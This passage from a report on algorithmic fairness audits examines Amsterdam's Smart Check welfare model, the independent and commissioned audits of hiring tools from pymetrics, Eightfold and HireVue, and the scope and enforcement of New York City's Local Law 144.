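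| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that every group would bear a similar share of needless investigations. It reweighted the past cases in the training data according to the applicant's nationality and whether the case had merited investigation. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, but it widened a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

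Before the pilot, the city said in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others.

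Part of this reversal may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a relative difference of 22%, *z* would be about 1.8, just short of statistical significance. The project's manager wanted another year or so of testing, but admitted that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a bias very hard to justify.

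The council's advice changed the model's inputs, but the pilot's results ended the project. The council's objection may have helped indirectly by making it riskier for a politician to defend a biased model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and listening to the council sooner would have saved some of that money.

### Participation-washing and the replies to it

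In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look legitimate, or takes their work without giving anything back. They count unpaid labour as participation, such as when web users label images by solving CAPTCHAs. They add that the workshops cities require before approving a building project can become a performance. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) share the concern about co-optation and recommend asking who mainly benefits from participation.

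An accurate description of a consultation can hide stakeholders' objections. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits Amsterdam's Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". The council did give such input, but that description omits that it had asked the city to stop.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues that this happens because institutions record only the kinds of participation that fit their forms, such as meetings held and themes raised. The paper examines 22 documents from three US cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment and reported six community meetings about it. The stakeholders named in an evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families the algorithm scored did not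 appear as participants in any of the documents. This is good evidence about what the records leave out, but documents can't show whether an official changed a decision after hearing a complaint and didn't record it. Pandey and Saxena also chose the cases to illustrate different versions of their theory, so the cases can't show how often it holds.

As remedies, Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who contribute. Payment deals with exploitation, but a company can pay people well and still ignore what they say.

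Companies find it harder to ignore what people tell them in consultation if they publish a response to every concern. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger of such responses and defines participation as influence that can be linked to a change in the system or its governance. Mushkani similarly wants records to show which decisions people influenced and how their input reached those decisions. In Amsterdam, such a ledger would have listed the removal of age as accepted and the request to stop as refused, with the reason and the name of whoever refused it. A company could still refuse every request, but journalists, regulators and customers would know that it had.

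The strongest remedy is to give the people consulted power over deployment. In Oakland, California, the city council must consider the recommendation of a citizens' Privacy Advisory Commission before it approves surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission can therefore delay a purchase and force a public justification, although the council can overrule it. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021 but let the police define the emergencies in which they could bypass it. Legal power can become another formality without staff, access to documents and narrow exceptions.

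### When the statistics pass and people still object

Some people who still object to a model after a good test result are asking for a better test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. An auditor with enough data can check this. The gap widened for parents, a different group, which showed that he was right to worry about side effects.

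The council's main objection was that even a model with identical error rates for every group would lead the city to investigate people it should leave alone. Procedural safeguards may not help either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal slightly increased their trust in AI but did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

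In such a case, the auditor should report the test results and the objection side by side, and state that passing the tests does not settle whether the system should exist. Someone who answers to the public should then decide. Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of Smart Check only after years of work, in the month the pilot was due to begin, and one felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them.

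The people affected by a model should have great weight in deciding whether to use it, but giving them an automatic veto would also have drawbacks. When Amsterdam dropped its welfare model, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The city should have compared the model with the existing process, an improved manual process, and doing fewer investigations. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

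Consulted groups can also disagree with each other. When Facebook planned to encrypt all its messaging services, some privacy groups praised the decision, while civil rights and anti-hate groups worried that it would hide hate speech from the company. The number of organisations on each side is a poor guide to the decision, because it depends on whom the auditor invited. Looking for an arrangement that meets both concerns is more useful. For example, when a bias audit needs data on race, storing that data separately can meet both. If no such arrangement exists, the auditor can set out who would be harmed under each option, and the decision-maker should respond to each side's argument.

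In September 2020, Detroit's city council voted to keep the police department's facial recognition contract. Tawana Petty, a campaigner, objected that the technology was racially biased and that a mostly Black city was using it while mostly White cities were banning it. A councilman who supported the contract replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, which did not answer her point about race.

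## How far can an audit run or paid for by the developer be trusted?

Amsterdam tested its own welfare model, found signs that it wrongly flagged women more often than men, and ended the pilot. Organisations can therefore audit themselves honestly. But outsiders usually see only what an organisation publishes, so they need to know which parts of the audit the organisation could influence.

### What developers can do that outsiders can't

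Developers can give auditors material that testing a system from the outside would not reveal. In 2020 pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, paid a team at Northeastern University to audit its software. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report receiving the source code, confidential manuals, the working files for seven models and the data for one of them. They also watched an employee train, test and release a model.

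Developers can also act sooner. For example, pymetrics builds a separate model for each client's job and says it tests every model for adverse impact before using it on applicants. If no version passes, it doesn't release a model. In-house testing is also inexpensive because the developer already has the staff and data, so it can repeat the tests for every new version.

*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives an example of a developer acting on bias in its own system without disclosing it. Amazon discovered that its tool for analysing résumés was biased against women, and eventually shut it down without a regulator having to intervene. But it didn't tell the public, who learned of the bias a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

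### How a company can influence an honest audit

Suppose the supermarket's vendor wants a favourable result. It can mislead applicants without falsifying anything, even if the auditor does every calculation correctly. It can limit the audit to cashier jobs, where its tool treats men and women alike, and leave out supervisor jobs. It can supply only completed applications, so that people who gave up on an inaccessible form are missing from the data. It can ask the auditor to compare scores at the median instead of at the chain's cut-off, and it can publish its own summary in place of the auditor's report.

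An auditor who objects to such terms may lose the next contract. Brookings argues that auditing firms will care most about selling their services, and that sales will decide which firms survive. Financial auditors also depend on their clients' fees, but when a company collapses after an auditor has approved its accounts, investors lose money and blame the auditor. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company. A biased hiring tool rarely bankrupts anyone, and rejected applicants seldom learn enough to complain, so an auditor who misses the bias has less to fear.

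Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a product look fairer than the evidence warrants. This can happen even when the auditor is honest, because the company's publicity can make a correct but narrow finding sound broad.

### pymetrics and the auditors it paid

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 short games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from a sample of other players. The model scores applicants by how closely they resemble the employees. On average, it recommends 58% of applicants, and employers typically reject the rest.

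pymetrics (2023) told the public that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms". Its researchers also compared the selection rates of many groups and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. According to Bommasani and colleagues, however, that analysis reported only aggregate results, with nothing on individual positions.

The Northeastern team took unusual care to protect its independence. pymetrics paid the university, not the auditors, and it paid before the team delivered its findings, so it could not make payment depend on a good result. The team did not tell pymetrics which tests it would run. The company had 30 days to repair any problem before the team could discuss it publicly, but the team kept the final say over its text. The contract and the budget are available online.

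Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics' software applied the four-fifths rule and that its models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the employee data that a client supplies, and failed. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team considered reasonable protection. The team was "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to its stated limits.

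Those limits were substantial. The team agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the way pymetrics measured it, and not to test combined groups such as Black women. It did not examine the annual checks that pymetrics says it runs on real applicants, or whether the games predict performance at work. pymetrics itself drew the random sample of models. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, although according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

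### What happened to real applicants

Unlike the earlier auditors, Bommasani and colleagues had the outcome of almost every application from December 2018 to December 2022. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests.

| Applicants | Pass rate, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
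|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The first column matches the company's own analysis. Black applicants passed at 90% of the White rate, above the four-fifths threshold. The other columns show the gaps that pooling hid. After correction, 8 of the 48 computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of the 64 sales positions. If Black applicants to the 82 affected positions had passed at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

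The 25.9% is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 30.7%. The researchers' own announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of Black applicants. The affected positions attracted more applicants than average, so their share of applications is much larger than their share of positions. Having more applicants also makes a gap easier to detect.

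Bommasani and colleagues could also examine whether the same people fail at every position they apply for, a question that a company would have little reason to put in an auditor's contract. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, more than would be expected if the outcomes were independent. An audit that compares groups within one job can't detect this.

### An agreement without a veto

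pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no control over the conclusions. It could read a draft for 30 days and require the researchers to delete confidential information, but it could not change or block the findings. It could delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start repairs immediately and have the paper describe them.

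Pymetrics still had some power over the study. It could have refused to take part. It could also have ended the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data, though they would have kept their right to publish. The agreement also barred them from sharing the data and required them to delete it at the end of the term, so other researchers can't check the results without a new agreement. The study still counts as an independent audit because pymetrics didn't control it and couldn't veto it, but it depended on the company's willingness to be examined.

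The results have other limits. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups, and the researchers could test fewer than half of the positions for Black applicants. They expect they undercounted the people affected. The true percentage of affected positions could be higher or lower than 10.6%, since the untested positions may differ from the tested ones. The test came from US law, but the applicants came from many countries, and London was their most common city.

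Because the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, they could not tell whether the models were valid, or whether pymetrics could have built fairer ones that worked equally well. Their findings would justify an investigation of the affected positions but do not prove unlawful discrimination.

### How both findings can be right

Wilson and colleagues found that pymetrics tested its models properly before release, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact after release. Both findings can be true. The company tested its models on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each protected group, and applicants for a particular finance job may play the games differently. pymetrics also used the reference group to choose between possible models, so a model could pass partly because it happened to suit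 those people. Some clients also had customised models, which the 2020 audit's conclusions did not cover.

Wilson and colleagues anticipated the first problem, warning that they could not directly audit how well the reference group represented real applicants. They took some reassurance from pymetrics' promise to check models annually against real applicants and replace any that failed. The later results suggest that those annual checks mattered more than anything the team examined. It is still unclear whether the checks failed, because the four years of data would still include any model that pymetrics retired after a bad result.

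The decision to exclude combined groups, such as Black women, also mattered, because an exclusion can leave out the people with the most to lose even when there is a respectable reason for it. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of the positions they could test for that group, and those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in studying combined groups, but the parties worried about the legal risk of choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise.

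Harver, which now owns pymetrics, commissioned a newer audit from BABL AI, using applications from 2024. In the results, which pymetrics reproduces in *Understanding Your Assessment*, Black applicants now had the highest pass rate of the main racial groups, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for White applicants. This may reflect a real improvement, but the mix of jobs may also have changed. The published figures combine all positions, as the company's earlier analysis did, so they can't show whether the gaps in individual positions have closed.

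Harver ran the tests itself, and BABL AI reviewed them. BABL AI states in its report that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free", and lists nine characteristics the audit did not cover, including age and disability. The summary for clients nevertheless concludes that the company's tools are "fair and unbiased".

### Eightfold: the vendor tests and the auditor reviews

Eightfold, whose matching software gives candidates up to five stars, divided the work the same way. Eightfold ran the tests in January 2026, and BABL AI issued its report in March. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) gives impact ratios of at least 0.93 for every racial group and 0.96 for men.

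BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) describes the previous year's audit of the same product, in which BABL AI read documents, interviewed employees, observed some of the testing and inspected samples of the data. Such a review can catch miscalculations and careless procedures. It is less likely to catch a company that has been selective about its data, because the auditor works mainly from what the company provides.

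BABL AI's verdict was "pass", which mainly means that the company tested its product and managed the risks properly. Under the 2025 criteria, a company with an impact ratio below 0.8 had to explain the possible causes but could still pass, so readers have to look at the ratios to learn how the groups fared.

Those ratios rest on a small part of the data, because Eightfold had no information on race for 85.6 million of about 101 million records, or 85%. Under the method described earlier for missing data, the true scoring rate of Asian candidates could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows that the result depends on assuming that candidates who state their race resemble those who don't. Eightfold could narrow the range by publishing the scoring rate for the 85.6 million records without race data.

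Eightfold says it counted candidates who scored at or above the median, while New York City's rules count only those above it. The difference could matter because scores rise in steps of half a star, so many candidates may tie at the median. Suppose 70% of one group and 63% of another score at or above the median, for a ratio of 0.90. If 40% of each group score exactly at the median, only 30% and 23% score above it, and the ratio falls to 0.77. Eightfold's page does not give the number of ties.

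Eightfold is more candid than pymetrics about what the audit means. It announces "We passed", but also explains that no audit can certify a model as free of bias and that this one addresses only the New York law. It also discloses the number of missing records, so readers can see this weakness.

### HireVue: one assessment and a press release

In its audit of HireVue, ORCAA consulted outside groups more than most auditors do but tested very little. According to Brookings, ORCAA examined the documentation of a single assessment and concluded from it that the assessment met the legal standard. It did not analyse HireVue's data independently or test its models. ORCAA acknowledged in its report that the assessment did not represent HireVue's other models.

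Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit in a press release and of placing the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, so anyone who wanted to compare the two had to promise confidentiality first. Brookings accepts that the audit may have helped HireVue improve its products, which is a good reason to commission one but does not give the public a reason to rely on it.

Brookings also points out that academics with other income did the more thorough audit, of pymetrics, while a firm that depends on its clients did the less thorough one, of HireVue. Two audits are too few to show that money made the difference. The two companies also agreed to very different levels of access, and an auditor who didn't need the fees would have learned little more from the documents HireVue's auditor had.

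### Audits that need no permission

Some audits avoid the problem because the company has no part in them. In 2021 Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job advertisements on Facebook in the UK and let Facebook's algorithm choose which adults would see them. Facebook's statistics for advertisers showed that the audience for a mechanic's job was 96% men and the audience for a nursery nurse's job was 95% women.

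Global Witness ran similar tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, and took complaints to equality bodies with local partners. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Neither decision was legally binding, but both followed tests that Meta had not commissioned and could not stop.

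The method worked because Facebook tells every advertiser the sex of the people who see an advertisement. It does not tell them people's race, so the same test could not have measured a racial gap directly. Hiring software is even harder to test from outside. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. That is a serious fault that a comparison of group averages could miss. But unlike Bommasani and colleagues, a tester who submits CVs can't see how a vendor's real applicants fared.

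### Checks under a court's supervision

A court can provide access and force a company to act on the results. The US housing department's 2019 charge against Facebook led to a lawsuit by the Justice Department, which Meta settled in June 2022. The civil penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum, but Meta also had to change how it delivered housing advertisements. It built a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the two differ too much by sex or estimated race.

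In January 2023 the parties agreed on targets for the end of that year. The difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would verify the results, and the court would oversee the agreement until June 2026. Meta still ran the system and supplied the data, as Eightfold does, but it could not change the measure or the target alone, and missing the target would have had legal consequences.

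Court supervision is slow and narrow. Nearly five years passed between the charge and the deadline for the targets, which applied only in the United States. The race figures were also estimates, subject to imputation error. Court supervision suits a few large companies whose conduct has already led to a case, but it would be hard to extend to every vendor of hiring software.

### Which remedies would help?

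A regulator could assign auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. The best evidence for doing this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and many of those firms reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

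Bias audits are harder to recheck than measurements of chimney emissions, because two competent auditors of the same hiring tool may choose different groups, cut-offs and ways of combining jobs. Having a regulator assign the auditor would therefore work better if the regulator also fixed those choices. An assigned auditor who had accepted the scope of the 2020 pymetrics audit would probably have reached the same conclusion as the Northeastern team.

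Pooled funding would avoid having vendors pay their auditors directly. Every vendor would pay into a fund, and a body that the vendors do not control would pay the auditors. Wilson and colleagues explain that the alternatives have drawbacks, since payment by the audited company raises doubts about the auditors' objectivity, while unpaid audits would exclude people without other income and exploit graduate students. The fund would need enough money for difficult audits, and its managers would have to resist pressure from the companies that contribute. The fund would not by itself oblige a vendor to hand over any data.

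Some protections need no new institution. Brookings recommends that auditors collect their fee before they deliver results, have no other financial relationship with the company, keep their tests secret and examine a representative sample of models. The Northeastern team met most of these conditions. A client could also require results for each position, a sample that the auditor draws, and a link to the full report in any public summary. Laws on auditors' independence can make some of these terms compulsory, but a large customer could demand them in a contract today.

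Researchers who work without permission need protection from the companies they study. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertisements from volunteers, saying that their methods broke its rules. A legal safe harbour could protect public-interest research from lawsuits and account bans, provided that the researchers safeguard personal data. This would help with audits like Global Witness's, but it wouldn't give researchers access to records that only the company holds.

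Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to those records. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places a similar requirement on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Mandatory access would probably have done more than any other remedy to reveal the gaps at pymetrics, because the crucial evidence was the outcome for each position, regardless of who paid for the analysis. A law would have to protect applicants' privacy and specify which researchers qualify.

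Relying on volunteers also puts open companies at a disadvantage. pymetrics let outsiders examine its code and later its results, and the examination of its results brought it damaging publicity. Vendors that shared nothing avoided the comparison, and nobody knows whether their gaps are smaller. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage other companies from sharing data or even from asking applicants about race. A duty that applied to every large vendor would remove that disadvantage.

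## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City made employers, rather than vendors, responsible for bias audits. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. It was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

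### What the law requires

The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

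Suppose the supermarket chain gives each applicant marks from the tool, a work sample and an interview, and each counts for a third of the total. The law doesn't apply. If the chain raises the tool's share to 40% and cuts the others to 30% each, the law applies, although the software and the scores are the same. The official weight also doesn't reliably show how much the tool influences the result. If nearly everyone gets similar marks for the work sample and the interview, the tool's score will determine who gets the job even when it counts for only a third.

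The law also applies only to people who have applied for a particular job. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, explains that the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply. Workday's Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters, may therefore fall outside the law when recruiters use it this way.

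Employers must make sure that an audit has taken place, though a vendor may arrange one for all its customers. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. The duty therefore falls on employers, who often have neither the data nor the code an auditor needs.

An auditor counts as independent if it can judge impartially, had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and has no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or vendor. The audited company can still choose and pay the auditor, so these are usually commissioned audits. The city doesn't approve auditors. In a comment on the draft rules, one member of the public objected that auditors were unregulated and might favour large clients (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*).

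The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary has to give the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and impact ratios for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, but it can keep the auditor's full report private.

Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool. NYU Langone, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, objected that the wait would prolong staff shortages. The department largely solved this by letting employers post one general notice on their websites and then use the tool for any vacancy, though this makes the notice easier for applicants to miss. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but employers don't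 have to offer one unless other laws require it.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to change or stop using a tool, whatever the audit finds, although laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include an invented example in which an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of the Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of the Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

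Auditors have to compare results only by race and sex, so an audit can ignore age and disability. They don't have to consult applicants or anyone else. After the city took public comments on the rules, the department required auditors to disclose how many people they had left out because their race or sex was unknown, but it also let them omit impact ratios for small groups. The auditing firm Holistic AI warned that the formula for scoring tools could give misleading results when scores cluster around two separate values, but the department kept it. According to Gerchick and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of the comments by Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

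### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. Wright and colleagues report that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

Researchers found no audit for about 95% of the employers. An employer in this group may not use automated tools, or may have decided that its tools don't count. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody would think to look. It may also have an audit that it prefers to hide. Some of these employers are breaking the law and some are not, but an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it means that researchers can count only the employers that comply.

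Employers also have reasons not to publish an audit. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination claim, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published one. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination case can cost. In principle the total could be higher, because the law also treats each failure to notify an applicant as a separate violation. PwC published an audit while reserving the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its tool, which is a cautious response to both risks.

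Employers with bad results have the most to lose by publishing, so the published results are probably better than those of hiring tools in general. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, and employers don't have to audit human recruiters for bias. Another commenter on the draft rules complained that recruiters typically scan a CV for ten seconds and decide on instinct, leaving no record to check.

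### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which 31 organisations had posted and 11 auditors had produced. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, but that software doesn't always include a tool the law covers.

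At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. The city's categories produce 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups, so the 53% is not a rate of discrimination.

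All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four fifths of a White group's. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

Auditors did not calculate the ratio consistently. No ratio should exceed 1 when the benchmark is the group with the highest selection rate, yet 54% of audits contained one that did. Auditors disagreed, for example, about which groups could serve as the benchmark. A group with a 45% selection rate has a ratio of 0.75 against a group at 60%, but 0.90 if the auditor passes over that group and uses one at 50%.

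Many audits also lacked basic information:

| What readers could not find | Share of audits | Do the rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The race or sex of some applicants | 83% | No, but the auditor must report how many people this affects |
| The date the employer began using the tool | 86% | Yes |
| The jobs for which the employer used it | 62% | Not explicitly |
| The auditor's name | 3.4% | Not explicitly |

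In several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. This is why so many of the impact ratios (70% under the broadest assumption described earlier) could actually have been below 0.8.

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, as the rules normally require. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records, and the source of the remaining 9% was unclear. The department set no standards for test data, to leave room for "flexibility and development of best practices". At least one auditor used a standard programming function to generate applicants' scores at random. If a computer draws everyone's score from the same range, about half of each large group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is. The law requires "testing" of the tool, and random scores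 do not come from the tool, so it is doubtful that such an audit qualifies.

Audits that used real records had problems too, because employers can pool their data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that contained many identical figures, and Gerchick and colleagues think the figures probably came from the same analyses. The rules may well permit this. But someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from such an audit how much of the data came from JetBlue, or whether JetBlue's own use of the tool disadvantages anyone.

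Several organisations also erased their earlier results by posting the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one. An applicant who wants to challenge last year's rejection may find only this year's figures. Of the 25 reports found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024. Again, outsiders can't tell whether the other employers ignored the annual deadline or stopped using the tool.

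Despite these gaps, some companies made broad claims. One dashboard showed a tool's results entirely in green, for "clear", although the audit had used only test data. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law left bad actors room to cherry-pick.

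### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the agency she then led had no expertise in AI or discrimination, was given no new resources for the law when it passed, and had received few complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. People can complain about a missing audit, summary or notice, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page explains. But in its guidance, the department asks them for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer never told them about the tool.

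Complaints also often failed to reach the department. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Its auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

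The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

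Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which would gain business from stricter enforcement and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, gives the same figures for the 32 companies.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to search for them. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the state had found. The last refusal is the hardest to defend, because the department did not need to search for those violations.

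Wright and colleagues believe that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. The Comptroller's reading seems better. The law's text does not make enforcement depend on a complaint, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

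In 2026, the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. That year, Mayor Zohran Mamdani also gave it more money and staff, and it gained a research and analytics division for complex investigations. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in The Chief, reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools now. The changes at the department weaken its old excuse that it lacked resources. They are evidence of the city's intentions and capacity, but they don't show that audits have improved.

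### Scope, metric or enforcement?

Stricter enforcement would quickly improve the audits that employers already publish. An inspector could demand the missing dates and reject randomly generated scores. It would take much longer to find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, because the inspector would have to establish how much weight each employer gives to a score. An employer could then adjust the weights to fall outside the law's scope.

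The metric would still be a problem even if every covered employer complied. An employer could publish a pooled ratio, of the kind that hid the gaps at pymetrics, and calculate it at a median score that it never uses as a cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores and explaining how the auditor combined the data. These changes would make the published figures more useful to applicants.

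But the law's narrow scope is its most serious fault, because a better metric helps only when an employer accepts that the law applies. Among the 391 employers that the students checked, a better metric would have improved 18 audits and revealed nothing more about the other 373 employers. Weak enforcement made this worse, since an employer that was unsure whether the law applied could decide that it didn't, with little reason to fear being checked.

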